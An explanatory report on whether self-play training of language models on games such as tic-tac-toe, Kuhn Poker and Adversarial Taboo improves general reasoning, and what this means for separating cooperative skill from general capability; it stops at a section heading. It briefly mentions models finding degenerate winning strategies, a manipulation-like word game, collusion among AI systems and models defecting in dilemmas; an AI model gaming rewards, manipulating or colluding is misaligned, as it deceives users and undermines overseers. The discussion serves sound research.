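# Does training language models on games and negotiation improve their general reasoning?

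## What is being claimed, and what is needed to follow it?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to answer questions and work through problems. Since 2024, several research groups have tried using games for this further training. They have a model play simple text games, often against a copy of itself, and reward it for winning. They then test it on mathematics and science questions. Scores went up in several of these studies.

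In *SPIRAL*, for example, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), only on tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple trading game. Its average over eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Repeating the run with three random seeds gave 44.5% again, give or take half a point, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the gain.

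The dispute is over what caused the rise. Liu and colleagues hold that play develops habits of reasoning, such as working through cases one by one, and that these carry over to mathematics. A more modest explanation, called elicitation, is that the pretrained model could already do much of this, and the training made it use the ability more reliably. Some of the rise might also come from the model learning to finish its answers in a form that the marking program can read. These explanations can all be partly true.

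### Imitation, reinforcement and the verifiable reward

A pretrained model can be trained further by imitating good answers, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect answers with the reasoning written out and adjust the model's parameters so that it gives those texts a higher probability. When a stronger model wrote the answers, the procedure is called distillation. Either way, a person or a model has to write the answers beforehand.

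Reinforcement learning does without them. The model writes its own attempt, a reward function turns the attempt into a number, and the training algorithm makes that attempt more or less probable in future. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to output $y$ on prompt $x$. In its simplest form, one update moves the parameters in the direction

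$$(R(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient term is the change in parameters that makes $y$ more probable. $R(y)$ is the reward, and the baseline $b$ is an estimate of the model's average reward. The advantage, $R(y) - b$, sets the size and direction of the update. Suppose the reward in some game is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the player who moves first averages 0.3. With 0.3 as the baseline, that player's advantage is 0.7 for a win, −0.3 for a draw and −1.3 for a loss, so a draw makes the moves that led to it slightly less likely.

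The output $y$ includes both the model's move and the reasoning it wrote beforehand. A win therefore reinforces the whole text, including any reasoning steps that didn't help. This is how training on a game could change the way a model works through an algebra problem.

The reward had commonly come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which presents a family of language models, replaced that model with a program that checks the output, and introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A correct answer earned 10 points and anything else earned 0. The roughly 30,000 prompts were school and competition mathematics problems, plus instructions where a program can check whether the model complied.

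A game supplies a verifiable reward in much the same way, because the program that enforces the rules also determines who won. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score every game as +1, 0 or −1 from each player's point of view. They note that games offer an unlimited supply of play and an opponent that improves along with the learner. No person has to write problems or mark answers. But the program verifies only the result, and a player can win with poor reasoning. Liu and colleagues list this risk among their limitations, since a model might find a degenerate strategy that wins, but they report seeing no significant instances.

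### Self-play and three kinds of game

In self-play, copies of one model play all sides of a game and learn from the outcomes. This method produced strong backgammon programs in the 1990s and later the Go program AlphaGo. A language model can play both sides with a single set of parameters, and the prompt specifies which player it is on each turn.

What the model can learn from the outcomes depends on the game's payoffs. In the tables below, A picks a row and B picks a column, and each cell lists A's payoff, then B's.

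In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. For example, in matching pennies, players A and B each show one side of a coin. A wins if the sides match, and B wins if they differ.

| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| A shows heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| A shows tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

In self-play here, the two seats' rewards always sum to zero, however well or badly the model plays, so training cannot maximise the total. Li and colleagues therefore treat each seat in turn as the learner and hold the other seat's moves fixed.

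In a common-payoff game all players receive the same reward, and the whole difficulty lies in coordinating. Two friends who cannot reach each other have to guess where to meet:

| | B goes to the station | B goes to the café |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to the station | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to the café | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and build up one shared score, is a richer example.

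In mixed-motive games, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, A and B might divide ten coins by each claiming 4 or 6, with neither getting anything if the claims total more than ten.

| | B claims 4 | B claims 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A claims 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 6 |
| A claims 6 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

Both players want to stay out of the bottom right corner, but each would like the other to be the modest one. Bargaining is mixed-motive in this way. So are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by letting the others down, but all end up worse off if everyone does so.

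A game's scoring determines what kind of game it is, whatever the story around it. The trading game in SPIRAL gives two players wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, which they value differently, so some trades benefit both. The trading alone would make the game mixed-motive, but the training reward is zero-sum, so either one player wins and the other loses, or they draw. The model practises making offers and counteroffers but gets no credit for joint gains as such.

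### Near and far transfer

Transfer is a change in performance on tasks that were not part of the training. Near transfer is to tasks that resemble the training tasks, such as another game, and far transfer is to tasks that do not, such as a mathematics test, though the distinction is rough. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) more formally defines the transfer value of a game G for a game H as the expected improvement in a given model's play at H from training it on G. This value depends on the model, so poker has no general transfer value that applies to all models.

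A model that improves on tasks similar to its training (near transfer) may not improve on dissimilar ones (far transfer). In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), training on simplified versions of Tetris and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) improved a model's results on other games and on planning tasks, but not on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, or BIRD, a coding test. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a model that learned from moves ranked by a search procedure. The model, Qwen3-4B-Base, raised its win rate from 15% to 45% on games it had not trained on, and the study also reports transfer to mathematics, which it measured separately.

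Near transfer is also hard to predict. In *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) found that for some dialogue games, training the model on other games improved its performance more than training it on the game itself. They also compared how training on each game changed the model's parameters. They expected better transfer between games that produced similar changes, but found almost no such pattern.

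The training method can matter as much as the training content. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions. The average mathematics score rose from 27.7% to 53.8% with reinforcement learning and to 49.8% with imitation. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions in a conversation, reinforcement learning raised the average from 45.7% to 53.2%, but imitation lowered it to 21.1%. Transfer to other tasks can therefore be negative, which mathematics scores alone would not have shown.

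Huan and colleagues summarize this with a transferability index, which divides the relative gain elsewhere by the relative gain in mathematics. The index can mislead when the gain in mathematics is small. A second imitation-trained version lost less than the first on the same non-reasoning tasks, falling to 29.0%, but its index was far worse (−250 against −41) because it gained little in mathematics. Plain differences in points are cruder but harder to misread.

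### The benchmarks and their scores

Four of the tests come up again and again in this literature.

MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from American school competitions. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) sorted the full collection into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. A program checks only the final answer against the correct one. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) picked 500 of MATH's test problems at random for evaluation and moved the rest into its training set.

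AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is much harder. Hendrycks and colleagues put its problems at their highest difficulty level. It is also small, with 30 problems a year. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses three years of the exam, which gives only 90 problems. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 9.6% to 19.7% on the 2024 problems after training on games, which means it solved about three more problems in a typical attempt.

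GPQA-Diamond is a subset of GPQA, a collection of 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled and motivated non-experts answered 34% of the full collection correctly, according to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024).

*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest of the four. It contains 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines, including law, history and psychology as well as the sciences. Most questions offer ten answers, so a random guess is unlikely to be right.

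The eight benchmarks in SPIRAL's average are these four, with AIME counted twice (2024 and 2025), plus three other mathematics tests. Each benchmark has equal weight, so a 30-problem AIME test counts as much as MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions. Because six of the eight test mathematics, calling the average "general reasoning" overstates its breadth.

A score also depends on how many tries the model gets. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@1 is the share of problems it solves in a single attempt. Liu and colleagues average 32 attempts on the small competition papers, which estimates the same quantity with less noise. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem that the model gets right with probability $p$ each time, and with independent attempts,

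$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 2%, pass@1 is 2% and pass@100 is about 87%. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both measures, while a model that solves each problem one time in twenty scores 5% on pass@1 and over 99% on pass@100.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but at large $k$ the original models caught up and overtook them, by about nine points at $k=128$ for one 32-billion-parameter model on the Minerva mathematics test. Because a model can guess correctly by luck in so many attempts, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand and found at least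 one sound derivation for most of the solved problems. They did not study games, but SPIRAL's figures are all single-attempt scores, and a rise in those alone doesn't show whether a model has gained a new ability or become more reliable at using one it already had.

The starting model also matters. A base model has only been through pretraining and tends to continue a text, while an instruction-tuned model has been further trained to answer requests. Yue and colleagues observe that base models often give unformatted or nonsensical responses unless the prompt includes examples. A marking program may reject such a response even when the model could have solved the problem, so a base model can score higher just by learning to give answers in the expected form. The same training on games raised Qwen3-4B-Base by 10.5 points but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is instruction-tuned, by only 2.0. The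 two models come from different families, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Why it matters for cooperation

Some people who work on AI risk want systems to become better at cooperating without becoming more capable in general, because they expect greater general capability to bring its own dangers. They want to raise cooperative capability, meaning skills such as negotiating or understanding a partner that enable an agent to reach joint gains, whether or not it chooses to use them. Their plan needs some form of separability, meaning that these skills can grow without comparable growth in everything else. If practice at a trading game also raises scores in algebra and physics, that is a spillover, and it weakens the case for the plan. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation in AI, helped fund SPIRAL, although Liu and colleagues set out to improve reasoning.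 SPIRAL's games reward beating an opponent, and its models have at most eight billion parameters, so conclusions about cooperative training, and especially about much larger models, need further evidence.

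## Who says cooperative skill can be advanced separately, and in what sense?

The researchers who set out the case for cooperative AI want cooperative skill to grow faster than skill in deceiving and coercing. Spillovers from game training would threaten the stronger claim that cooperative skill can grow without any growth in general capability. The researchers don't make that claim, and some of their own definitions make it unlikely.

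### What counts as cooperative skill

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) propose a field of research on helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They group the abilities needed for this into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and use small games to show why each matters.

To illustrate understanding, they imagine two researchers, A and B, choosing what to work on. B wants to work on problem X whatever A does. A is happy with either X or Y but wants to work on the same problem as B. A's payoff is 1 if they choose the same problem, −0.1 if A alone chooses X and 0 if A alone chooses Y. If A thinks B will choose X with probability $p$, A's expected payoff is $p - 0.1(1-p)$ from X and $1-p$ from Y, so A should choose X only if $p$ is above about 52%. If A knows what B wants, $p$ is close to 1 and the two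 work together. Otherwise A may choose Y, which leaves both worse off.

Understanding in this sense covers predicting what others will do, working out what they want, and tracking what they believe about one's own beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues also include understanding the world, meaning the ability to predict the consequences of one's actions, which they describe as the heart of single-agent reinforcement learning. An agent needs that ability even if it has no partners, so part of what they call cooperative capability is general capability.

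Communication matters when there is more than one sensible way to coordinate. Two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but a hunter who tries it alone does worse than one who settles for a hare. If one can say "stag" and the other believes it, they can hunt the stag together. When interests conflict, a listener has reason to doubt the speaker, but commitment may still work. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates makes cooperation worthwhile. Contracts, reputations and tamper-proof hardware can make such promises binding.

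Institutions change the game that players face. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Dafoe and colleagues use, mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a player who betrays a cooperator gets 1.5. If the game is played only once, both players have a reason to defect. Suppose instead that after each round there is a probability $\delta$ of another, and that each player permanently stops cooperating after a betrayal. Cooperating throughout is worth $1/(1-\delta)$ on average, while betraying is worth 1.5 once and nothing afterwards, so neither player gains by betraying when $\delta$ is at least one third. An institution that keeps bringing the same players back together can therefore produce cooperation without changing their abilities.

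Cooperation is easiest to advance separately through institutions, because that work need not involve training a model. The results on games are relevant to the skills that models learn through training, mainly understanding and communication.

### The same skills can do harm

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation overlaps with coercion, by which they mean getting something from others through threats or force. Each of their four categories has a harmful use.

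| Capability | Use in cooperation | Use in coercion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Seeing what a partner wants | Finding a target's weaknesses |
| Communication | Sending honest messages that others believe | Sending false messages that others believe |
| Commitment | Making credible promises | Making credible threats |
| Institutions | Designing rules that help everyone | Designing rules that secure obedience or serve a few |

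Cooperation can hurt outsiders even without coercion, as when firms agree to keep prices high. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call such unwanted cooperation collusion and treat it as one of three main ways groups of AI systems can fail. They recommend testing models for cooperative capabilities and for dangerous ones, such as manipulation, that may appear when models interact.

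Dafoe and colleagues think competition between groups has been among the greatest drivers of cooperative ability, and that exposing AI agents to it may be a good way to teach them to cooperate. But they add that it may then be hard to train cooperative skill without also training coercion and competition. Their point concerns groups, whose members have to work together to beat a rival. Two-player zero-sum games like SPIRAL's have no teammates, and Dafoe and colleagues say such games offer no opportunity to learn to cooperate.

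Their case for going ahead, even though the skills are so mixed, is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, much as chess lessons for both players leave the balance between them about where it was, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They offer this as a hypothesis and say the argument works best for coercion that moves wealth around without destroying any. It doesn't carry over easily to general capability, because equal improvement in every developer's systems wouldn't reassure someone who fears losing control of very capable AI.

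### Differential progress, and relative to what

Much of this draws on differential technology development, the idea of changing how fast some technologies advance relative to others. The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal, so people who can't stop a risky technology may still do good by speeding up whatever makes it safer or by slowing the risky part. In AI safety research, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses "differential safety progress" for technical improvements that raise a system's safety disproportionately to its other attributes.

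The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity backed by a 15-million-dollar philanthropic commitment, applies the idea to cooperation. It wants to favor progress on capabilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments over progress on dual-use capabilities, which also help with deception, manipulation or disempowering others. Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued for this priority in a seminar in the foundation's series *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022) and presented early work on defining and measuring cooperative intelligence.

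So the Foundation's standard is dual-use capability, and general capability matters only indirectly. The Foundation does say that work on cooperation could do harm by increasing general intelligence, because any gap between an AI system's goals and human goals becomes more dangerous as the system gets smarter. One could also argue that general reasoning is the clearest example of a dual-use capability, since it helps with lying as well as with mathematics. If so, a spillover into mathematics would count against a project by the Foundation's own standard.

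But a relative standard allows some spillover. Suppose ordinary AI development would raise cooperative and dual-use capability by 5 units each in a year, and a project adds 10 units of cooperative capability and 2 of dual-use capability. The project still counts as differential progress, even though dual-use capability has risen faster than it otherwise would have. Someone who wanted no added dual-use capability would reject it. In practice nobody has units like these, and the Foundation says that fully defining the skills of cooperative intelligence needs more research.

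*Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, which describes one of the Cooperative AI Foundation's high-priority areas for grants, leaves open how far the differential development of beneficial cooperative capabilities is possible and invites research on the question. It also asks applicants to distinguish capabilities from propensities, which this report calls dispositions.

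The distinction between cooperative capability and disposition matters when reading evidence about reasoning models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that Li and Shirado (2025) observed that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas. In the Foundation's own experiments, recent models consistently defected in dilemmas played only once, whether or not their reasoning mode was on. These experiments measure disposition, and they suggest that better reasoning alone won't make models inclined to cooperate. They don't show that cooperative capability is separate from reasoning, because a model that defects may understand its partner perfectly well. Dafoe and colleagues describe a case where better understanding ruins cooperation: if both players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round is the last, they can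 reason backwards from it and defect from the start.

These sources are not fully independent of one another, because they are linked through the Cooperative AI Foundation. Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel, who co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, are trustees of the foundation, as is Jesse Clifton. Several of Dafoe's other co-authors on that paper advise the foundation, and Lewis Hammond is its research director.

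### The Foundation's support for SPIRAL

The Foundation supported Liu and colleagues' study of zero-sum games, which may seem odd given these aims. The researchers name the Foundation in their acknowledgements among several funders, including Sony, Microsoft, DoorDash and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, but don't say what its money was for.

The Cooperative AI Foundation awarded $450,000, for 2023 to 2025, to Natasha Jaques, who is SPIRAL's corresponding author, and Sergey Levine. The project was to investigate the cooperative capabilities and tendencies of language models and to build a benchmark covering negotiation, deception, modelling other agents and moral reasoning. It was meant to help people defend against deceptive or coercive models and develop better methods for achieving cooperation in conversation. That description doesn't match SPIRAL, and the Foundation last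 updated its list of grants in December 2024, before SPIRAL came out, so it is unclear whether the grant paid for any of the work on SPIRAL.

Jaques is also an advisor to the Cooperative AI Foundation. The Foundation's rules allow advisors to receive grants, and external reviewers play an important part in assessing their applications (*Research Grants 2025*, 2025). These facts don't show whether the Foundation regards self-play on competitive games as progress on cooperation. Liu and colleagues leave cooperative games to future work.

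### Four senses of "separate"

Two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about separability, because the word has at least four senses.

Cooperative skill is *conceptually* separable if one can define and test it without including general capability in the definition. It is *statistically* separable if, across existing models, scores on cooperation tests vary independently of scores on general tests. It is *causally* separable if training that raises one leaves the other unchanged. It is *strategically* separable if training it improves general capability too little to affect the pace of AI development. Each kind of separability can hold when another fails, as some hypothetical cases show.

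| Holds | Fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Causal | Bargaining and algebra are plainly different tasks, but practice at bargaining raises algebra scores |
| Statistical | Causal | Existing models differ in bargaining mainly because some developers made them more agreeable, so the scores don't track algebra; a new course of bargaining practice then raises both |
| Causal | Statistical | Larger models are better at both bargaining and algebra, but teaching a model one bargaining procedure improves only its bargaining |
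| Causal | Strategic | Models learn to divide up work, no single model improves at anything else, and teams of them speed up AI research |
| Strategic | Conceptual | A small model gets better at predicting the results of its actions, which is general capability by definition, but much stronger models could already do this |

SPIRAL bears most directly on the causal sense, though its training was competitive. Whether cooperative skill can be advanced separately in this sense also depends on the training method. A model that learns to bargain through long chains of reasoning may also improve at mathematics, while one that memorises a few polite phrases may not. A result from one method would not settle what happens under the other.

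The fourth sense depends mostly on what other people are doing. A spillover of ten points in a small model makes little difference to the pace of AI if the large developers already have better ways to get the same gain. It could matter a lot if the method is new, works on large models and is free for anyone to copy. Liu and colleagues released their code, so the effect of their work on AI development isn't limited to the models they trained.

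*Cooperative AI*, an essay about what confuses beginners in the field, makes a strategic argument of this kind. It grants that the capabilities useful for cooperation are the same ones needed for deception, manipulation and extortion. But it argues that because other developers are building them anyway, the field should see its work as studying these capabilities and steering them towards beneficial uses, rather than advancing them. If that is right, separate advancement can fail badly in the causal sense without much harm to the field's purpose. The argument depends on the field adding little to these capabilities itself, so it would not easily cover a new training method that improves reasoning.

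In its 2025 call, the Cooperative AI Foundation says it avoids funding work that would probably happen soon without its support, such as work with commercially valuable results. This rule offers some protection, since it would presumably cover a method known in advance to improve general reasoning. But researchers may discover such a spillover only after finishing the work.

### Testing the statistical sense

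The statistical sense has the most developed test of the four. Ren and colleagues designed it for safety benchmarks because they suspected that many of them mostly measure how capable a model is. If so, a developer could train a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety. Any test of cooperation could have the same problem.

The procedure starts with a set of models and their scores on ordinary capability benchmarks. For language models Ren and colleagues used twelve, including MATH and GSM8K as well as tests of common sense and medical knowledge. They rescale each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no benchmark dominates because of its units. Write $z_{ij}$ for model $i$'s rescaled score on benchmark $j$. The capabilities score is a weighted sum,

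$$c_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j w_j^2 = 1,$$

where the weights $w_j$ are the ones that spread the models out as much as possible. Statisticians call this the first principal component. For the 26 chat models in the study, this single number captured about 71% of the variation in benchmark scores. It was 4.58 for Llama-3 70B Instruct and −7.56 for the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat.

The last step is to compare the capabilities score with the safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. With $n$ models and no ties,

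$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s rank on one measure and its rank on the other. Imagine five models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on a bargaining test. The squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho$ is 0.8, so the bargaining test hardly distinguishes itself from a capability benchmark. If the same models ranked 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 on bargaining, the sum would be 14 and $\rho$ would be 0.3.

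Ren and colleagues count a correlation with capability below 40% as low. The capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. The correlation is 78.7% for MT-Bench, on which a language model grades conversations by criteria meant to match human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. By this test both mostly measure capability, though people have often used them to measure alignment, meaning how well a model does what its users want. Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which benchmarks would prove independent of capability, which is a good reason not to rely on intuition about cooperation either.

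The test has limits when applied to cooperative skill. A low correlation may only mean that the cooperation test is noisy, since random scores would also look separable. With only 26 models, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.2, so a measured correlation of 30% is compatible with no relation or with a fairly strong one. The result also depends on which models are included. A sample running from half a billion parameters to many tens of billions will tend to show all scores rising together, while a sample of similarly strong models might not.

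A high correlation between two skills doesn't mean that training one improves the other. Children with bigger feet read better because they are older, and models that reason better may also bargain better because they are larger.

Some early results suggest that cooperative skill is linked to general capability. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had six language models play negotiation games against themselves and each other. Only the closed-source models could complete the tasks, and the cooperative bargaining games were the hardest. Closed-source models were generally the strongest at the time, so this is roughly what one would expect if negotiating skill rises with capability. The evidence is weak, though, because six models are too few for a useful correlation, and a model that can't finish a negotiation may just have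 trouble following the rules of a long exchange, which would reveal little about how well it bargains.

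## How does self-play on competitive games work, and what gains were reported?

In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested a model before and after training it on a word game. Their method, SPAG, produced small gains, and self-play probably accounts for less than half of them. SPIRAL, which appeared the following year, did without most of the outside help that SPAG relied on and reported larger gains, though with newer models and on different tests.

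### SPAG and the secret word

In Adversarial Taboo, an attacker sees a secret word and tries to make a defender say it without realising. The attacker can talk about anything related to the word but can't say it. The defender tries to work out the word and can guess at any point, which ends the game. The defender wins if the guess is right and loses if it is wrong. If the turns run out first, the game is a draw.

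If the word is "umbrella", the attacker might ask what the defender carries on wet days. A defender who replies "an umbrella" loses, but one who wonders why the attacker is asking can announce the word as a guess. The attacker therefore has to steer the conversation towards the word without making the aim obvious. A program can determine the result by searching the defender's messages.

Cheng and colleagues trained two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B. Neither followed the rules reliably at first, so the researchers had GPT-4, a much stronger model, play against itself on 30,000 words. They then trained the two smaller models to imitate the winners' messages.

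Self-play came next, in three rounds. In each round they froze a copy of the model, had the copy play both sides with thousands of common English words, and then trained the model on the stored games. This is offline training, meaning that the model learns from games an earlier version played. The update weights each message by

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(u \mid s)}{\pi_{\bar\theta}(u \mid s)}\,\hat A,$$

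where $u$ is the message, $s$ is the conversation so far, $\bar\theta$ stands for the frozen copy's parameters and $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage. The fraction corrects for the mismatch between the two versions. If the copy gave a message a probability of 0.02 and the current model gives it 0.03, the message counts one and a half times as much.

Cheng and colleagues found that negative advantages from lost games could make training unstable and damage the models' general command of language, so they trained each role only on the games it had won. They also added a penalty for moving far from the frozen copy, and mixed in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions with model-written answers, to keep the models from losing their other abilities.

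They then tested the models on eight benchmarks, none of which is mainly a mathematics test. MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, covers many academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a varied set of difficult tasks. Two more contain school science questions, and the other four test logic, everyday physics, following a dialogue, and working out what a pronoun refers to. The overall score is the geometric mean of the eight scores, which is the eighth root of their product.

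| Training so far | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then Alpaca without self-play | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| Imitation, then two rounds | 52.19 | 56.52 |
| Imitation, then three rounds | 52.58 | 56.75 |

LLaMA-2-7B gained 3.4 points in total, but it gained 2.0 from imitation and Alpaca alone, which leaves about 1.4 for self-play. The same subtraction leaves about 1.0 of Baichuan's 2.5-point gain. After one round, the difference is only 0.5 points for LLaMA and 0.3 for Baichuan.

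LLaMA and Baichuan both improved in every round of self-play, and more Alpaca training doesn't seem to explain the gains. When Cheng and colleagues trained the original LLaMA model on Alpaca for three rounds, its score peaked at 50.82 in the second and then fell. Baichuan's score dropped below its starting point with the same training. The self-play models also won more often against GPT-4 as the rounds went on, so they were getting better at the game too.

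Cheng and colleagues also tried two guessing games without an adversary, Twenty Questions and Guess My City. LLaMA-2-7B's overall score was 47.8 after self-play on the first and 48.8 after self-play on the second, compared with 49.2 for the untrained model. They take this as support for adversarial games. But most of the loss from Twenty Questions comes from MMLU, where the score fell from 45.8 to 37.9. If MMLU had stayed at its original value, the overall score would have been 48.9. In the Alpaca runs, MMLU also fell to 35.2 after one round and returned to 44.2 after two, so a single low MMLU score isn't reliable evidence that the game caused the drop. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Guess My City did poorly because its range of topics is narrower.

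The attacker wins by leading the other player to say something against their own interest while hiding that purpose. In Dafoe and colleagues' terms, this is closer to manipulation than to cooperation. Cheng and colleagues didn't study whether their models had picked up habits such as cheating or bluffing, but they warn developers to check for them.

### What SPIRAL changed

Liu and colleagues released SPIRAL in June 2025, revised the paper in March 2026 and presented it that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference. They saw SPAG's offline updates and its reliance on a single word game as limits to overcome.

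| | SPAG | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Adversarial Taboo | Tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker, Simple Negotiation |
| Preparation | Imitation of GPT-4's games | None |
| Source of the training games | A frozen copy, renewed twice | The current model, at each of 400 steps |
| Results used | Wins | Wins, draws and losses |
| Other training text | Alpaca | None |
| Penalty for moving away from an earlier version | Yes | No |

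Some of SPAG's gain may come from GPT-4's writing or from Alpaca. SPIRAL's training includes no text from a stronger model and no mathematics problems, so any gain must come from the interaction of the games with what the models learned in pretraining.

A SPIRAL game runs as follows.

1. A program picks one of the games and sets up the starting position.
2. It sends the model a prompt that describes the position and says which player the model is.
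3. The model writes out its reasoning and then, in a separate marked part of the reply, its move. The program acts only on the move.
4. The program updates the position and prompts the same model as the other player. The two seats alternate until the game ends.
5. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets −1, or both get 0 for a draw. No turn before the end earns anything.

The model then learns from both seats at once. Write $\tau$ for the record of a finished game $G$, and $p$ for the seat, which is 0 for the player who moves first and 1 for the other. $T_p$ is the set of turns on which that player moved, $s_t$ is the position at turn $t$, and $y_t^{(p)}$ is everything the model wrote on that turn. The parameters move in the direction

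$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{p \in \{0,1\}} \sum_{t \in T_p} A_{G,p}(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(y_t^{(p)} \mid s_t, p, G\big)\right].$$

This is the basic update from the start of the report, summed over every turn by both players and averaged over games. $A_{G,p}(\tau)$ is the advantage for that player in that game.

All of a player's turns in a game get the same advantage, so a win also reinforces an early blunder that the opponent missed. Training favors good moves only over many games, because they occur more often in wins than in losses.

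The same model plays both sides, so its opponent improves whenever it does. Liu and colleagues checked this during training on Kuhn Poker by having the model play the version of itself from 16 steps before. At the three points they report, it won between 50.9% and 52.3% of the games. The near-even score means the opponent was keeping pace, but two players who had both stopped improving would also score about evenly, so evidence of progress has to come from other opponents and tests.

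### A separate baseline for each seat

In many games one seat is better than the other. The player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win from that seat is less impressive than a win from the other. Liu and colleagues handle this with role-conditioned advantage estimation, which keeps a running average of the reward for each seat in each game and measures every result against it. The two formulas are

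$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\, R_p(\tau),$$

$$A_{G,p}(\tau) = R_p(\tau) - b_{G,p}.$$

Here $R_p(\tau)$ is the reward for seat $p$, $b_{G,p}$ is the baseline for that seat, and $\alpha$ is the decay, which controls how slowly the baseline changes. All baselines start at 0. Liu and colleagues use a decay of 0.95, so a result loses half its weight after about 14 more games, and the baseline can follow the model as its play changes.

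Suppose the first player's baseline in tic-tac-toe is 0.40. The algorithm updates the baseline before it computes the advantage, which gives:

| First player's result | New baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.43 | 1 − 0.43 = 0.57 |
| Draw | 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.38 | 0 − 0.38 = −0.38 |
| Loss | 0.95 × 0.40 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.33 | −1 − 0.33 = −1.33 |

A loss from the better seat therefore changes the model more than twice as much as a win. (Using the old baseline would give 0.60, −0.40 and −1.40. Updating it first just shrinks every advantage by 5%.)

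The second player's figures are the same with the signs reversed, because the two rewards always add up to zero. The second player gets an advantage of −0.57 when it loses, a small penalty because the loss was expected, and 1.33 when it wins.

A single baseline shared by both players would have almost no effect, because each game adds a reward and its exact opposite, which keeps the shared average near zero. Suppose the first player averages a reward of 0.40, for example by winning 70% of games and losing the rest. Without separate baselines, most updates would make whatever the first player wrote more likely and whatever the second player wrote less likely, whether it was good or bad. These effects would cancel out over infinitely many games, since a model can't make all its possible outputs more likely at once, but they add a lot of noise in a batch of 128 turns.

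### Thinking collapse

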